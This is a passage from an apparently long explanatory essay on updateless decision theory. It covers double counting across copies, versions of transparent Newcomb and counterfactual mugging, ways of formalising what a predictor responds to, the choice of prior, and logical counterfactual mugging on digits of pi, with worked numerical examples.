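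The identical rooms case shows the same thing without involving a calculator. A copy could reach the right price of 67 cents by treating tails as twice as probable as heads and counting only its own purchase. If it keeps those probabilities but also counts the other copy's purchase, it expects to gain (2/3) × 2 × (1 − c) − (1/3) × c from buying at price c. It will therefore pay up to 80 cents, even though paying more than 67 cents loses money on average.

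*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) contains a similar calculation for Sleeping Beauty, a thought experiment about someone who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and cannot remember an earlier waking. She chooses Left or Right at each waking. Left pays 5 on heads, and Right pays 2 per waking on tails, so before the toss Left is worth 2.5 and Right 2. A "thirder" gives heads a probability of one third when she wakes. If she also reasons evidentially, she values Left at 5/3 and Right at (2/3) × 2 × 2 = 8/3, and chooses Right.

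Beliefs weighted by the number of copies can also reward an agent for making copies. In a commenter's example, an agent that wants to give money to charity can spend $10 on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. If it wins, it plans to make a thousand extra copies of itself with the same evidence. Its weight on winning is 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01, against 0.99 on losing, so it values the ticket at about $91, even though the expected payout is $1.

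### Can an agent update and still bet correctly?

An agent can update in the calculator bet if it then counts only its own winnings. It compares 0.99 × $1 with 0.01 times the possible loss, so it risks up to $99. A selfish agent does this, and so does a causal agent that cares about every copy but counts only the effects of its own bet. One reader pointed out that, besides evidential reasoning, any theory that updates and then counts the agent's logical influence on its copies seems to make the same mistake.

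A weaker form of updating rules out only worlds where nobody makes the agent's observation. In a large universe, some copies see "true" whether or not X is true, so the agent rules out nothing, keeps the probability of X at one half and bets correctly. This corresponds to the "halfer" position in Sleeping Beauty, on which waking up leaves the probability of heads at one half. But *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* describes a case in which an evidential halfer chooses an option worth 4/3 beforehand over one worth 2, because her choice is evidence about what she does in another very similar situation, and this distorts her calculation.

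Some readers thought Christiano's agent had left out the copies that see "false". Suppose the agent takes itself to be choosing for all N copies and considers a policy of betting on whatever the display shows. Whether X is true or false, 0.99N copies win and 0.01N lose, so updating on the display makes no difference, and the agent again risks up to $99. Another reader defended accepting the original bet because the decision affects how many copies bet. The decision does have that effect, but the calculation with the prior already includes it and still gives an average loss of about $4.50 per copy.

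Christiano thinks the remaining disagreement about transparent Newcomb problems may be about what the agent values. He imagines two copies in separate worlds, each with a button. If copy A presses, A loses $1 and B gains $2, and if copy B presses, nothing happens. Before either copy knows which one it is, both want to press. Once A learns that it is A, it will press only if it still cares about B. On this view, A has learned nothing that counts against pressing, and if it refuses, that is only because it is selfish.

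#### Double counting with proofs

An agent can make the same mistake when it learns by proving something, which suggests that logical knowledge is not exempt. In another commenter's example, Y1 and Y2 are independent mathematical statements, each with probability one half, and X is the statement that both are true. Half of the N copies try to prove Y1 and the other half try to prove Y2. Each copy succeeds whenever its statement is true, and no copy has time to try both.

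A bookmaker makes each copy an offer before it starts, and a second offer if it succeeds.

| Outcome for a copy | First bet | Second bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own statement is false | $0 | No offer | $0 |
| Its own statement is true, the other false | +$1.10 | −$1.20 | −$0.10 |
| Both statements are true | −$1.00 | +$0.70 | −$0.30 |

The first bet has an expected gain of 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.25 × $1.00, or 2.5 cents, so the copy accepts. After proving its own statement, it gives X a probability of one half. If X is true, the other group has also succeeded, and all N copies win the second bet. If X is false, only half of them can lose it. The copy therefore expects a total gain of 0.5 × $0.70N − 0.5 × $1.20 × N/2 = $0.05N and accepts again. An agent that accepts both bets can lose money but never make any. An agent that chooses by the prior accepts the first bet and refuses the second,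 because a policy of accepting the second is worth 0.25 × $0.70N − 0.5 × $1.20 × N/2 = −$0.125N.

A set of bets like this, each acceptable to an agent but losing overall, is called a Dutch book. Conitzer had published one with almost the same structure in 2015, involving two sleepers who may wake in a white or black room.

The commenter considered the case against updating on proofs somewhat weaker than the case against updating on observations. As far as the commenter could tell, the lottery ticket example has no counterpart for proofs, and situations like the one with Y1 and Y2 are rarer than unreliable readings about mathematical facts. The commenter also noted that, unlike in the calculator bet, a copy that proved Y1 has to treat its choice as evidence about copies that proved Y2. If it counts only copies that proved Y1, it bets at even odds, as it should. Another reader replied that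 this difference depends on which other agents' choices the agent counts with its own, and not on mathematics. The bets would work in the same way if Y1 and Y2 were independent claims about the universe, such as the value of the Hubble constant (the rate at which the universe expands) and the density of ordinary matter, and decisive experiments replaced the proofs.

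## How can a decision problem say what the predictor responds to?

Anyone who states a decision problem with a predictor has to specify which of the agent's possible responses the predictor works out, because this can change which act is right. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees $1,000 in a small box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in a large one. In the full-box version, which Yudkowsky and Soares use, Omega fills the large box if and only if the agent would leave the small box behind on seeing the large one full. In the empty-box version, Omega fills it if and only if the agent would leave the small box behind on seeing the large one empty. If Omega never errs, the four possible policies have these results.

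| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Result in the full-box version | Result in the empty-box version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Leave the small box | Take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both | Leave the small box | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the empty-box version, the best policy takes both boxes when the large one is full. Omega does not consider what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so taking the extra $1,000 cannot cost the agent the million. The agent can safely update on a full box, because its response changes neither the chance of seeing one nor the value of any other branch, but it cannot safely update on an empty box, because its response to an empty box determines whether it sees one. In the full-box version, it can safely update on an empty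 box but not on a full one.

If Omega errs 1% of the time, the best policy in the empty-box version is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990. But an agent that follows this policy and finds the box empty leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing. In the full-box version, an agent that finds the box empty loses nothing by taking the $1,000.

Demski illustrated the difference between updateless and updateful theories with an agent that sees an empty large box, and wrote that the updateless agent leaves the small box. A reader replied that the example was wrong because Omega considers what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so an agent that sees an empty one should obviously take both. Demski and the reader each gave the right advice for a different version of the problem. Demski had listed several versions in a footnote and remarked that the differences don't matter much on most theories he knows.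 That is true of causal and evidential decision theory, which recommend taking both boxes in every version. For an updateless agent, the version determines when it should take the extra $1,000. If Omega fills the large box only for an agent that would leave the small box whether the large one is full or empty, the updateless agent should never take the extra $1,000.

Some philosophers say only that Omega fills the large box if it predicts that the agent will leave the small one, without specifying what the agent observes. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that an agent can then make every prediction false. If the agent takes both boxes when the large one is full and leaves the small one otherwise, Omega is wrong whatever it predicts. A second problem arises if the agent leaves the small box when the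 large one is full and takes both otherwise. Either prediction then comes true, so the description does not determine whether the agent gets $1,000,000 or $1,000. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the philosopher Christopher Meacham dealt with the first problem by banning the policies that cause it. They prefer a predictor that forecasts the agent's response to one specified observation.

### Programs that run the agent

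Dai's world programs require the author of a problem to specify that observation. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the program for counterfactual mugging runs the agent S on the input "heads" when Omega really asks for money. On the other branch, it calls a function, Omega_Predict, with S and "heads" as its arguments. The second argument is the queried observation. One can write the full-box version of transparent Newcomb in the same style:

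```
def world():
    if predict(S, "full") == "leave small box":
        large = 1000000
        seen = "full"
    else:
        large = 0
        seen = "empty"
    if S(seen) == "take both":
        return large + 1000
    return large
```

Replacing "full" by "empty" in the second line gives the empty-box version.

The notation can also describe a predictor that lacks some observation. In the rainy variant of counterfactual mugging, the averaging Omega runs the prediction once on "tails, dry" and once on "tails, rain" and combines the answers. The bare-input Omega runs it only on "tails". McAllister's formal version requires a problem to start with a list of every input the agent might receive. For the bare-input Omega, this list must include "tails" without any weather, which the agent receives only in a simulation.

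An agent can sometimes tell from such a program that updating is safe. In another of Dai's examples, an urn contains five red and five white balls, and a program draws them one at a time. Before each draw, the agent sees the colours drawn so far and reports a probability of red, which the program scores. The agent's answer to one sequence of colours never affects its score for another, or the chance that another appears. The best policy is therefore to report the share of red among the remaining balls, as an updating agent would. That share is 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two.

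But the dependence may not be visible in the program. A world program can contain a different program that always gives the same output as S, or one that agrees with S only on some inputs. A predictor of the latter kind might reliably predict what S does on dry days but not on rainy ones. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) notes that a control problem usually states explicitly how the outcome depends on certain variables. He sets out to explain how an updateless agent can control a program that has no parameters and no explicit control variables. Such an agent has to discover which parts of the program depend on its choice.

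Forum writers have disagreed about whether the world program should contain the agent. One preferred to give the program to the decision theory as input and have it return only a strategy. The payoff can then depend only on which acts the agent would take, which rules out problems such as "you get a dollar if your source code is a prime number". Another replied that people live inside the world they are trying to control. Even if only a strategy is returned, whoever writes the problem must still specify which entries of the strategy the predictor reads.

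### A whole person or a simple rule

Dai's input X includes this morning's weather and what the agent ate for breakfast, so a human predictor who made her forecast yesterday cannot have had all of it. If we take X literally, nearly every predictor lacks some observation, and "heads" in Dai's program is shorthand for a much longer input.

Soares distinguishes a person from the decision rule that the person uses in simple problems. He imagines that Omega has a little sister, Omicron, who can easily tell whether someone would take one box but cannot work out what they would draw on a whiteboard. She needs only the person's decision rule to predict their choice of boxes, but she would have to reproduce the whole person, with everything they had seen and felt that day, to predict the drawing.

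Soares gives a similar example about himself and Carlsmith. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone. Soares expects that he and Carlsmith would choose alike, because they would do the same short calculation. If each had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, they would probably fail to match, because their choices would depend on details that they do not share.

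On this account, the agent partly determines what Omicron can predict. If the agent reduces Omega's offer to an abstract problem about a coin and two sums of money, the weather plays no part in its decision, so Omicron can predict its answer without knowing the weather. She can't do this if the agent lets the rain influence its decision. Soares admits that someone still wavering over Newcomb's problem puts much more of their whole self into the choice than he does. Omicron would presumably find that person harder to predict.

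This explains how a predictor can be accurate without knowing most of what the agent observes. But to know whether it can pay on the bare input and still refuse when it is raining, the agent needs to know both how it makes decisions and how Omega makes them.

### Graphs with a node for the agent's policy

Functional decision theory represents the dependence with arrows in a graph that has a separate variable for the function's output on each observation. In the full-box version of transparent Newcomb, one would draw an arrow to the prediction from the output on "full", and in the empty-box version, from the output on "empty". An agent that sees a full box in the empty-box version then considers changes to a variable with no arrow to the prediction, so it takes both boxes. If the predictor doesn't know the weather, one adds a variable for the function's output on an input that omits the weather.

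Nobody yet has a general method for constructing such graphs, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent does not need one. It only has to ask how this predictor's forecast would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output, and people seem to answer such questions fairly well with rules of thumb.

Another difficulty is that a fixed algorithm has only one output on a given input, so supposing a different output means supposing something logically impossible. One forum writer suggested that the agent instead suppose it has different source code, which means its programmers did something else. A critic described an agent that repeatedly gets $10 for turning left and $5 for turning right. To consider turning right, it must imagine a version of itself that turns right despite this record. Such a version might be more likely in a very different world where turning right pays $100,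 so the agent might turn right. The proposal avoids the contradiction, but it can make the payoff seem to depend on the agent's choice in a way that it doesn't.

MacDermott and colleagues use a mechanised causal graph. Each ordinary variable, such as the decision or the prediction, has a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which is the same as its policy in a problem with one decision. They draw an arrow from the decision rule to the mechanism of the prediction. In transparent Newcomb, another arrow goes from the prediction to the decision, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before acting. Adding an arrow from the decision back to the prediction would create a loop, which these graphs do not allow.

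They also show that choosing a decision rule is not enough to make an agent updateless. Suppose an agent compares rules but conditions on seeing a full box. A rule that leaves the small box then appears to be worth $1,000,000 and one that takes both $1,001,000, so the agent takes both, as if it had compared acts. It must also stop conditioning on its observations. The formula for the expected utility of a rule then becomes

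E(U | do(decision rule = r))

with no observation in it.

This treatment separates whether an agent should update on an observation from whether it counts logical connections as well as physical ones, two features of functional decision theory that are easy to confuse. An updateless causal agent leaves the small box in transparent Newcomb but defects against its twin, because changing its own rule does not physically change its twin's. A functional agent that updates cooperates with its twin but takes both boxes in transparent Newcomb.

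However, the same mechanised graph fits both versions of transparent Newcomb, with an arrow from the decision rule to the prediction's mechanism. The versions differ in the probabilities attached to that arrow, which specify how the prediction varies with the rule. Showing the queried observation in the graph would require splitting the decision rule into one variable per observation. A bare-input predictor needs one more change, because a rule for an agent that always sees the weather has no entry for "weather unknown".

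### Reading the dependence from probabilities

An evidential theorist might try to avoid such graphs by treating the agent's plan as ordinary evidence. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines an agent that does this by conditioning on its whole future policy, including what it would do in situations it may never meet. Formally, the agent keeps every possible history consistent with the policy and discards the rest.

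They ask whether such an agent could make rain less likely by planning to do something improbable if it rains. Suppose the chance of rain is one half, and the agent thinks it would dance in the rain with probability 10%. The histories that fit the plan "dance if it rains" are the dry ones, which have a total probability of 0.5, and the rainy ones in which the agent dances, which have a total probability of 0.05. Given the plan, the probability of rain is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. The plan seems to influence the weather, but only because conditioning on it discards most of the rainy histories.

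Everitt and colleagues answer that the agent usually cannot exploit this, because they allow only plans the agent would still want to carry out later. Once it is raining, dancing is usually not the best act. An updateless agent cannot rely on the same safeguard, because in counterfactual mugging it pays after tails even though paying no longer looks best by its updated beliefs.

A forum commenter concluded that the agent should not condition on the statement "if it rains, I dance", which is true whenever it stays dry. It could condition instead on the statement that its algorithm returns "dance" on the input "rain". This removes the false link with the weather, but assumes that there is a fact about what the algorithm would do in the rain even on a dry day. Someone who denies such facts can still say that Omega computes something and calls it "what the agent would have done". On that view,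 Omega has no correct way to compute it, so the problem has to specify the computation Omega uses.

### Demski's decision problems

Demski's definition lets the problem carry out such computations. Philosophers often describe an agent's beliefs at one moment and the acts available to it. Demski calls this a decision-point. He thinks it is not enough to define a decision problem, because it does not specify how an agent could get into that situation. He defines a decision procedure as a function that takes a decision-point and returns an act. A decision problem is a function, possibly a random one, that takes a decision procedure and returns a utility and a record of what happened. It may run the procedure on several decision-points, but it may not read the procedure's source code.

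The full-box version first runs the procedure on a decision-point where the large box is full, and uses the answer to fill the box or leave it empty. It then runs the procedure on what the agent actually sees, so every procedure gets a definite result. One reader objected that transparent Newcomb makes no sense with a perfect and honest Omega, because it is then impossible to take both boxes when both are full. Under Demski's definition, a procedure can return "take both" when run on the full-box decision-point, and the large box is then left empty.

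Demski contrasts this with the smoking lesion problem. In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer $1,000,000. A causal agent smokes whether or not it has the lesion, so smoking is no evidence of the lesion among agents like it. If it knows this about itself, it can't believe the statistics in the problem apply to it. Demski concludes that nobody can consistently put a causal agent into this problem.

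To make this precise, he offers two conditions for whether the beliefs in each decision-point are calibrated, meaning that they match what really happens. Observation calibration requires, roughly, that the agent's beliefs after an observation match the frequencies in the worlds where that observation occurs. But Omega may also run the procedure on an observation in a world where it never occurs. Subjective-state calibration is stricter because it counts these imagined runs too, and requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate across all runs, real and imagined.

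In the full-box version, Omega runs a causal agent on a full box, the agent takes both boxes, and Omega leaves the large box empty. In that run, the agent was wrongly certain that the box was full, which subjective-state calibration rules out. To repair the problem, Demski has Omega imagine an agent that sees only what appears to be a full box and knows that it may be imaginary. This resembles the earlier proposal that an agent should give some probability to being a simulation.

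The two conditions also differ in how they treat a predictor that leaves out the weather. Observation calibration lets Omega run the agent on the input "tails, weather unknown", with even odds of rain. Under subjective-state calibration, the agent cannot simply believe that the coin landed tails, because it receives this input only in a simulation that Omega runs after heads.

Finally, suppose Omega works out what the agent would do in the rain and then discards the answer. Rain is still a queried observation, but the agent can safely update on it if nothing else links its response to rain with other branches. Under observation calibration, the unused simulation makes no difference. Under subjective-state calibration, an agent that sees rain must allow for being in that simulation, and whoever writes the problem may have to adjust other runs to keep the agent's beliefs accurate. A complete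 problem must therefore specify both which observations the predictor queries and what it does with each answer.

Demski leans towards observation calibration because he thinks it covers more problems, though he says he might come to think the two conditions are equally general. Under observation calibration, an updateless agent with the right prior does best. Demski acknowledges that David Lewis, a founder of causal decision theory, rejected a requirement of this kind. Lewis wanted a theory that could advise agents who were slightly irrational, especially about themselves. Demski thinks it is unfair to describe a problem wrongly to an agent and then blame the agent for its answer, but he grants that real agents are often miscalibrated and that a better account would describe how they learn.

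All five approaches can describe a predictor that lacks an observation, though some need an addition.

| Approach | What represents the predictor's dependence | What a predictor without the weather needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dai's world programs | The inputs on which the program runs the agent | An input that omits the weather |
| Functional decision theory | Arrows from the agent's output on each input | A variable for the output on that input |
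| Soares's simple rule | The part of the agent that the predictor reproduces | A rule that does not use the weather |
| Mechanised causal graphs | An arrow from the decision rule, with its probabilities | An extra entry for "weather unknown" |
| Demski's decision problems | The decision-points on which the problem runs the procedure | A decision-point that leaves the weather open |

### Why a description of the predictor is not enough

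The notation helps only someone who already knows how the predictor works. A story that begins "Omega predicts what you will do" fits the full-box version, the empty-box version and many others. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about Leonard Savage's classical framework, in which each act comes with a probability for every outcome. They say Newcomb's problem cannot be properly formalised there, because it isn't clear what those probabilities should be. Evidential and causal decision theory would assign different ones, so anyone who fills them in has already chosen between the two theories.

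Authors often describe the predictor by her accuracy, but accuracy does not show what she responds to. Suppose 99% of people take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem, and the predictor always leaves the large box empty. She is right 99% of the time, yet an agent gains nothing by taking one box. Separate success rates for people who take one box and people who take both would reveal that she always makes the same prediction, but even these rates can mislead. In the smoking lesion problem, a doctor who looked for the lesion could predict quite well who would smoke without responding to anyone's decision.

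Yudkowsky and Soares describe a test that distinguishes the two kinds of correlation. If a causal agent is offered a binding commitment to take one box before the predictor makes her forecast, it accepts, because the commitment raises the chance of a million dollars. If it is offered a binding commitment before the cancer spreads not to smoke, it refuses, because the commitment does nothing for its health. One can extend the test to single observations. In the empty-box version, a commitment to leave the small box on seeing the large one empty is worth almost a million dollars to an agent that would otherwise always take both. In the full-box version, the same commitment has negative value. But the agent must already know how Omega works to see which commitment is valuable.

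MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an experimenter could estimate the effects of decision rules by assigning them to agents at random. If the four policies of transparent Newcomb were assigned this way before Omega acts, the results would quickly distinguish the two versions of the problem. In one version, Omega fills the large box for agents whose rule is to leave the small box on seeing the large box full. In the other, Omega fills it for agents whose rule is to leave the small box on seeing the large box empty. But where the dependence is purely logical, they say, nobody can yet explain how an agent could learn what it needs to know, even in principle.

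Watching ordinary players is less informative. In the empty-box version, the best policy takes both boxes when the large one is full. An onlooker who expects full boxes to go only to people who leave the small one will therefore record a mistake every time an agent wins $1,001,000, even though Omega predicted correctly. If all the players instead make the same choice whether the large box is full or empty, Omega's predictions appear perfect in either version, and the onlooker cannot tell from the record which version it is.

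The predictor and the agent may also describe the same input differently. The agent may think of its input as "tails, rain, Tuesday", while Omega's notes contain only "asked to pay after tails". Omega has forecast the agent's response to this observation only if that response must match the agent's response to the shorter description. Neither description on its own specifies whether the two responses must match.

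### When the agent does not know which Omega it faces

An agent that is unsure how the predictor works can treat each possibility as a different world and include them all in the updateless sum. In the earlier example of counterfactual mugging in the rain, the agent is asked to pay $100 on dry days and $12,000 on rainy ones. It knows that it faces either the observant Omega, which predicts how the agent will respond in the actual weather, or the all-or-nothing Omega, which gives the prize only to an agent that would pay in both kinds of weather.

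| Policy | Ex ante value with the observant Omega | Ex ante value with the all-or-nothing Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in both | $1,975 | $1,975 |
| Pay only when dry | $2,475 | −$25 |
| Pay only in the rain | −$500 | −$3,000 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Let p be the probability of the all-or-nothing Omega, and suppose that it is independent of the coin, the weather and the agent's policy. Paying in both is worth $1,975 whatever p is. Paying only when dry is worth

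(1 − p) × $2,475 − p × $25 = $2,475 − $2,500 × p

so paying in both is better when p exceeds 20%. Below that, the agent should refuse in the rain, even though there is some chance that its refusal will cost it the prize on dry days. A mere possibility that the predictor links the branches is therefore not enough to change the best act. It has to be likely enough for the size of the payment. If the rainy-day payment were $15,000, p would have to exceed 50%.

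An agent that updates on the rain never makes this comparison. It will pay either Omega at most $10,000 in the rain, so it refuses for every value of p. When p is one half, its policy has an ex ante value of $1,225, $750 less than the agent could have had.

The result depends on p, and it is hard to say where p should come from. Omega's record may not help, even if it is long and perfect. Players who would pay whatever the weather receive $10,000 on heads from either Omega, and players who would never pay receive nothing from either. The two Omegas behave differently only towards someone who would pay in one kind of weather and not the other. If no such person has ever played, the record gives no reason to change p.

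Suppose the agent instead finds Omega's notes, which reveal Omega's type. If the agent can respond to the notes freely, it should pay the observant Omega only when it is dry, and pay the all-or-nothing Omega whether or not it is dry. With p at 20%, this policy is worth 0.8 × $2,475 + 0.2 × $1,975 = $2,375, or $400 more than the best policy without the notes. But this assumes that each Omega forecasts what the agent would do after reading the notes. If Omega works out only what the agent would do without them, the notes are another side observation, and the agent needs to know how its response to them relates to the response Omega considered.

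The agent therefore cannot learn about the predictor without already assuming something about how the predictor treats what the agent learns. Eventually it has to rely on a probability it held before it saw the notes, the record or perhaps anything about Omega. The updateless rule uses the prior, but an agent that has just heard of Omega may start from a very different value of p than one that has studied it for years, and so choose a different policy.

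## From what state of knowledge should the policy be chosen?

In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent assigns heads and tails equal probability and is sure that Omega is honest, predicts well and makes offers of this kind. Carlsmith doubts that this state of knowledge is easy to find. To justify paying, the agent has to set aside how the coin fell but remember how Omega behaves. Someone who first hears of the game after the toss learns both at once, so no earlier moment in their life fits. There may never have been a time when anyone knew exactly how Omega behaves but not how the coin fell. Carlsmith is drawn to the idea of following the policy one would have wanted to commit to from some less informed position, but he finds it extremely unclear which position that is and which policy one would choose from it.

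### How much should the agent ignore?

The agent could choose its policy from maximal ignorance, as pure UDT does. Nesov points out that this fails in practice, because an agent that knows too little cannot compute the best policy or even write it down, and may no longer be able to say what it wants. The agent therefore has to keep some of its knowledge and decide how much. Nesov describes this as choosing a less informed adviser, such as a version of the agent that never saw the coin, and carrying out the adviser's policy. Two agents could also choose a common adviser that knows only what they both know.

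Nesov's account does not determine whether the adviser should know the weather. An adviser who doesn't know that it is raining can still make a plan for rain.

A policy chosen from a very ignorant prior can also be bad, as Demski showed in 2024. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability one half to living on Earth and one half to living in a world where lizards reward anyone who would act like an updating agent on Earth. Paying Omega is worth $4,950 on Earth, so it adds 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475 to the ex ante value. If the lizards give more than $4,950 to agents who would refuse to pay, the best policy is to refuse, even though the agent can see that it is on Earth. If the lizard world has a prior probability of only one in a thousand, the reward has to exceed about $4.95 million.

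Being on Earth is now a queried observation, because the lizards work out what the agent would do there. A broad enough prior will contain a hypothesis like this for almost any evidence, including rain. An agent with this prior can't rule out predictors that respond to what it does in the rain, and can ignore them only if they are too improbable, or offer too little, to change the best act.

One commenter replied that other imaginary creatures would reward the opposite behaviour, so these hypotheses might cancel out. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel. Another commenter noted that an ordinary Bayesian might believe in a god who rewards people for never eating apples. Demski thinks the problem is worse for updateless agents, because updating agents have ways of dealing with strange hypotheses that don't help updateless ones. For example,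 an agent that updates on being on Earth can dismiss the lizards.

### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about mathematics, argues that every choice of what to update on involves a trade-off. Information helps an agent respond to its circumstances, but if the agent lets its actions depend on that information, it may lose the benefit of coordinating with the versions of itself that would have learned something else.

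Suppose an agent can find out whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. A quiz host will pay $1,000 for the right answer. Omega also plays counterfactual mugging with this digit in place of the coin. It asks for $100 if the digit is even, and gives $10,000 if the digit is odd and the agent would have paid.

| Use of the digit | From the quiz | From Omega | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update on it in both cases | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
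| Ignore it in both cases | $500 | $4,950 | $5,450 |
| Use it only in the quiz | $1,000 | $4,950 | $5,950 |

An agent that foresees both meetings can adopt the third policy and avoid the trade-off. Soto accepts this, but thinks agents usually don't know which situations they will face or how a piece of information will matter in them. They also can't learn everything first and then decide what to use, because that decision would depend on what they had learned, which is the dependence they wanted to avoid.

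Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant, since it reacts to new information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the past self still has to decide which reactions to allow. The past self may decide badly, and there is no rule for identifying safe reactions that works for every prior.

Soto expects the problem to arise mostly in bargaining. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each would like the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does, and then does the opposite, never crashes. But an opponent who foresees this will drive straight on and win. A driver who commits to driving straight without looking may win, but if both do this, they crash. The result is a hurry to commit before learning anything, which he calls a commitment race.

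On this view, an agent may update on rain if its prior implies that nobody will exploit the dependence of its actions on rain. Soto thinks agents may discover that some kinds of information are usually safe to use, but he doesn't expect a simple boundary between safe and unsafe kinds.

### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

A prior can also leave out a possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that when an agent thinks of a new possibility, it adopts the prior it should have had at the outset if it had already conceived of that possibility. The agent then considers only the policies consistent with its past actions and follows the one that is best according to the revised prior.

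The post's example is a game of Chicken in which the other driver moves first and can predict Alice perfectly. An ordinary predictor swerves if Alice would drive straight whatever he does, and drives straight if she would swerve in response. A "crazy" predictor always drives straight. Alice doesn't think of crazy predictors until she sees the other driver coming straight at her. For illustration, winning is worth 1 to her, swerving alone −1 and a crash −10, and p is the prior probability she now thinks she should have assigned to the predictor being crazy.

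| If the predictor drives straight, Alice | Against an ordinary predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Ex ante value, p = 5% | Ex ante value, p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight | +1 | −10 | 0.45 | −2.30 |
| Swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If p is 5%, open-minded Alice drives straight even though she has already seen the other driver do the same, whereas an updating agent would swerve to save itself. If p is 30%, open-minded Alice swerves too. A "closed-minded" Alice, who ignores the new possibility, drives straight whatever p should have been.

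Open-mindedness can leave Alice worse off. If p is 30%, an ordinary predictor can foresee that driving straight will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he drives straight and she gets −1 instead of 1. Under *open-minded updatelessness*, Alice accepts this vulnerability because the policy is still the best one by the prior she now endorses. A commenter who had written about commitment races objected that agents would then race to influence one another's priors by behaving strangely. The reply was that others can gain this way only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to know from the start.

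This proposal doesn't specify whether to update on rain. An agent that already knew it might rain learns of no new possibility when it sees a wet street, so it keeps its prior and compares policies as before.

### Paying for the same coin every week

Demski's defence of open-mindedness begins with a repeated version of counterfactual mugging. The coin lands tails and the agent pays $100. A week later, Omega returns and asks for another $100 on the same toss, and it will keep doing so every week. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for each week the agent would have paid on tails.

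Each week's payment has an ex ante value of $4,950, as in the original problem. If money is worth the same to the agent however much it has already paid, the offer is as good in the hundredth week as in the first. So if paying once is the best policy under the prior, paying every week forever is too. Demski suspects that many people who would pay at first would later feel foolish for giving up so much for a heads branch that never happened.

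He describes a condition, Eventual Learning, under which the agent would stop paying. At time t, the agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it would have had after updating on everything observed up to an earlier time f(t). f(t) may lag far behind t, but it must grow without limit. Suppose the agent learns the result of the toss in week 1, and in week t uses its beliefs from week t/10, rounded down. It pays for nine weeks and stops in the tenth.

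| Policy over 100 weeks | Heads | Tails | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every week | +$1,000,000 | −$10,000 | $495,000 |
| Pay for nine weeks | +$90,000 | −$900 | $44,550 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Stopping costs $450,450 by the original prior, but saves $9,100 on tails. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that applications of UDT assume the agent has somehow acquired a sensible prior, while UDT may prevent the agent from learning one. He doesn't insist that a rational agent satisfy Eventual Learning.

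Another of his sketches treats the two branches as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will come five times, the agent has $500 in either branch, and it maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches. If it pays k times, the product is

(500 + 10,000k) × (500 − 100k)

This is 250,000 if the agent never pays, 6,150,000 if it pays twice, 6,100,000 if it pays three times and zero if it pays every time, so the agent should pay twice. Demski calls the analysis a toy. In the original problem, an agent in the tails branch has no reason to join such a bargain, because it only loses.

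Under Eventual Learning, when the agent updates on evidence depends on the evidence's age, not on whether a predictor responds to what the agent does about it. The agent eventually updates on last year's rain even if a predictor still responds. It doesn't yet update on this morning's rain even if no predictor responds, though in that case the delay does no harm.

Demski also considers keeping the updateless rule but restricting the prior so that no branch can forever influence what the agent should do in another. The agent would then come to behave as if it had updated on each observation. But this assumes the world contains few lasting links of this kind, and an agent that ruled them out might be wrong. Soto objected more generally that one cannot tell beforehand which updates are safe. Demski answered that in repeated problems an agent can pay some of the time and gain part of the benefit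 of each approach. Soto granted this but thought each single decision still posed the same choice.

### Counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi

The agent can also gain knowledge by calculating. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, cousin_it discusses a problem Dai raised. Omega again uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, this time the millionth digit, and asks for $100 if the digit is even. The agent can calculate the digit when Omega arrives, but it must choose its decision procedure earlier, when it cannot yet do the calculation.

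Now suppose that an AI has to write another program to meet Omega in its place, and that the AI will receive whatever the program earns. The AI only has to decide whether the program pays when asked. Making it pay amounts to taking a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI considers odd and even equally likely, the bet is worth $4,950 on average, so it writes a program that pays. To act as it would want such a program to act, the AI must also pay when it meets Omega itself, even if the digit's parity has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. Consistency therefore seems to require a fixed "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that the agent keeps using after it has proved or refuted them.

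The argument does not show when to fix this prior. An AI that had calculated the digit before writing the program, and found that it was even, would write one that refuses. Whether the program refuses depends on what the AI happened to know when it wrote it, so Carlsmith's question also applies to mathematical knowledge.

One reader thought the problem was not well defined. If the digit is odd, the agent can never correctly verify that it is even, so there seems to be nothing for Omega to predict. Since anything follows from a false statement, Omega can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". Another reader suggested that Omega go by the shorter proof. A third asked why an agent should lose money merely because someone finds a very short proof that the digit is odd.

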